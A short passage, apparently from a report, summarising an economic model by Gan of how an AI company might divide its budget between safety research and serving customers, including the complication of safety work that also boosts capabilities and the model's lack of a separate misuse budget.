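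Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, including some in which it also makes AI more capable. In the 10 without that side effect, a company that chose a fixed split in advance would do almost as well as one that knew which version was true. The side effect matters more than the differences among those 10 because it changes the amount of safety research that customers can fund within the same limit. So in this model, projects that improve both safety and capabilities make it harder to choose the right budget.

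The model has no separate budget for preventing misuse, so it can't show whether moving compute from misuse classifiers to misalignment research would make people safer, or whether a dollar taken from customers would do more good against misuse or misalignment. Answering these questions would require a second curve for misuse, with its own assumptions about the starting danger and how much each extra dollar reduces it.
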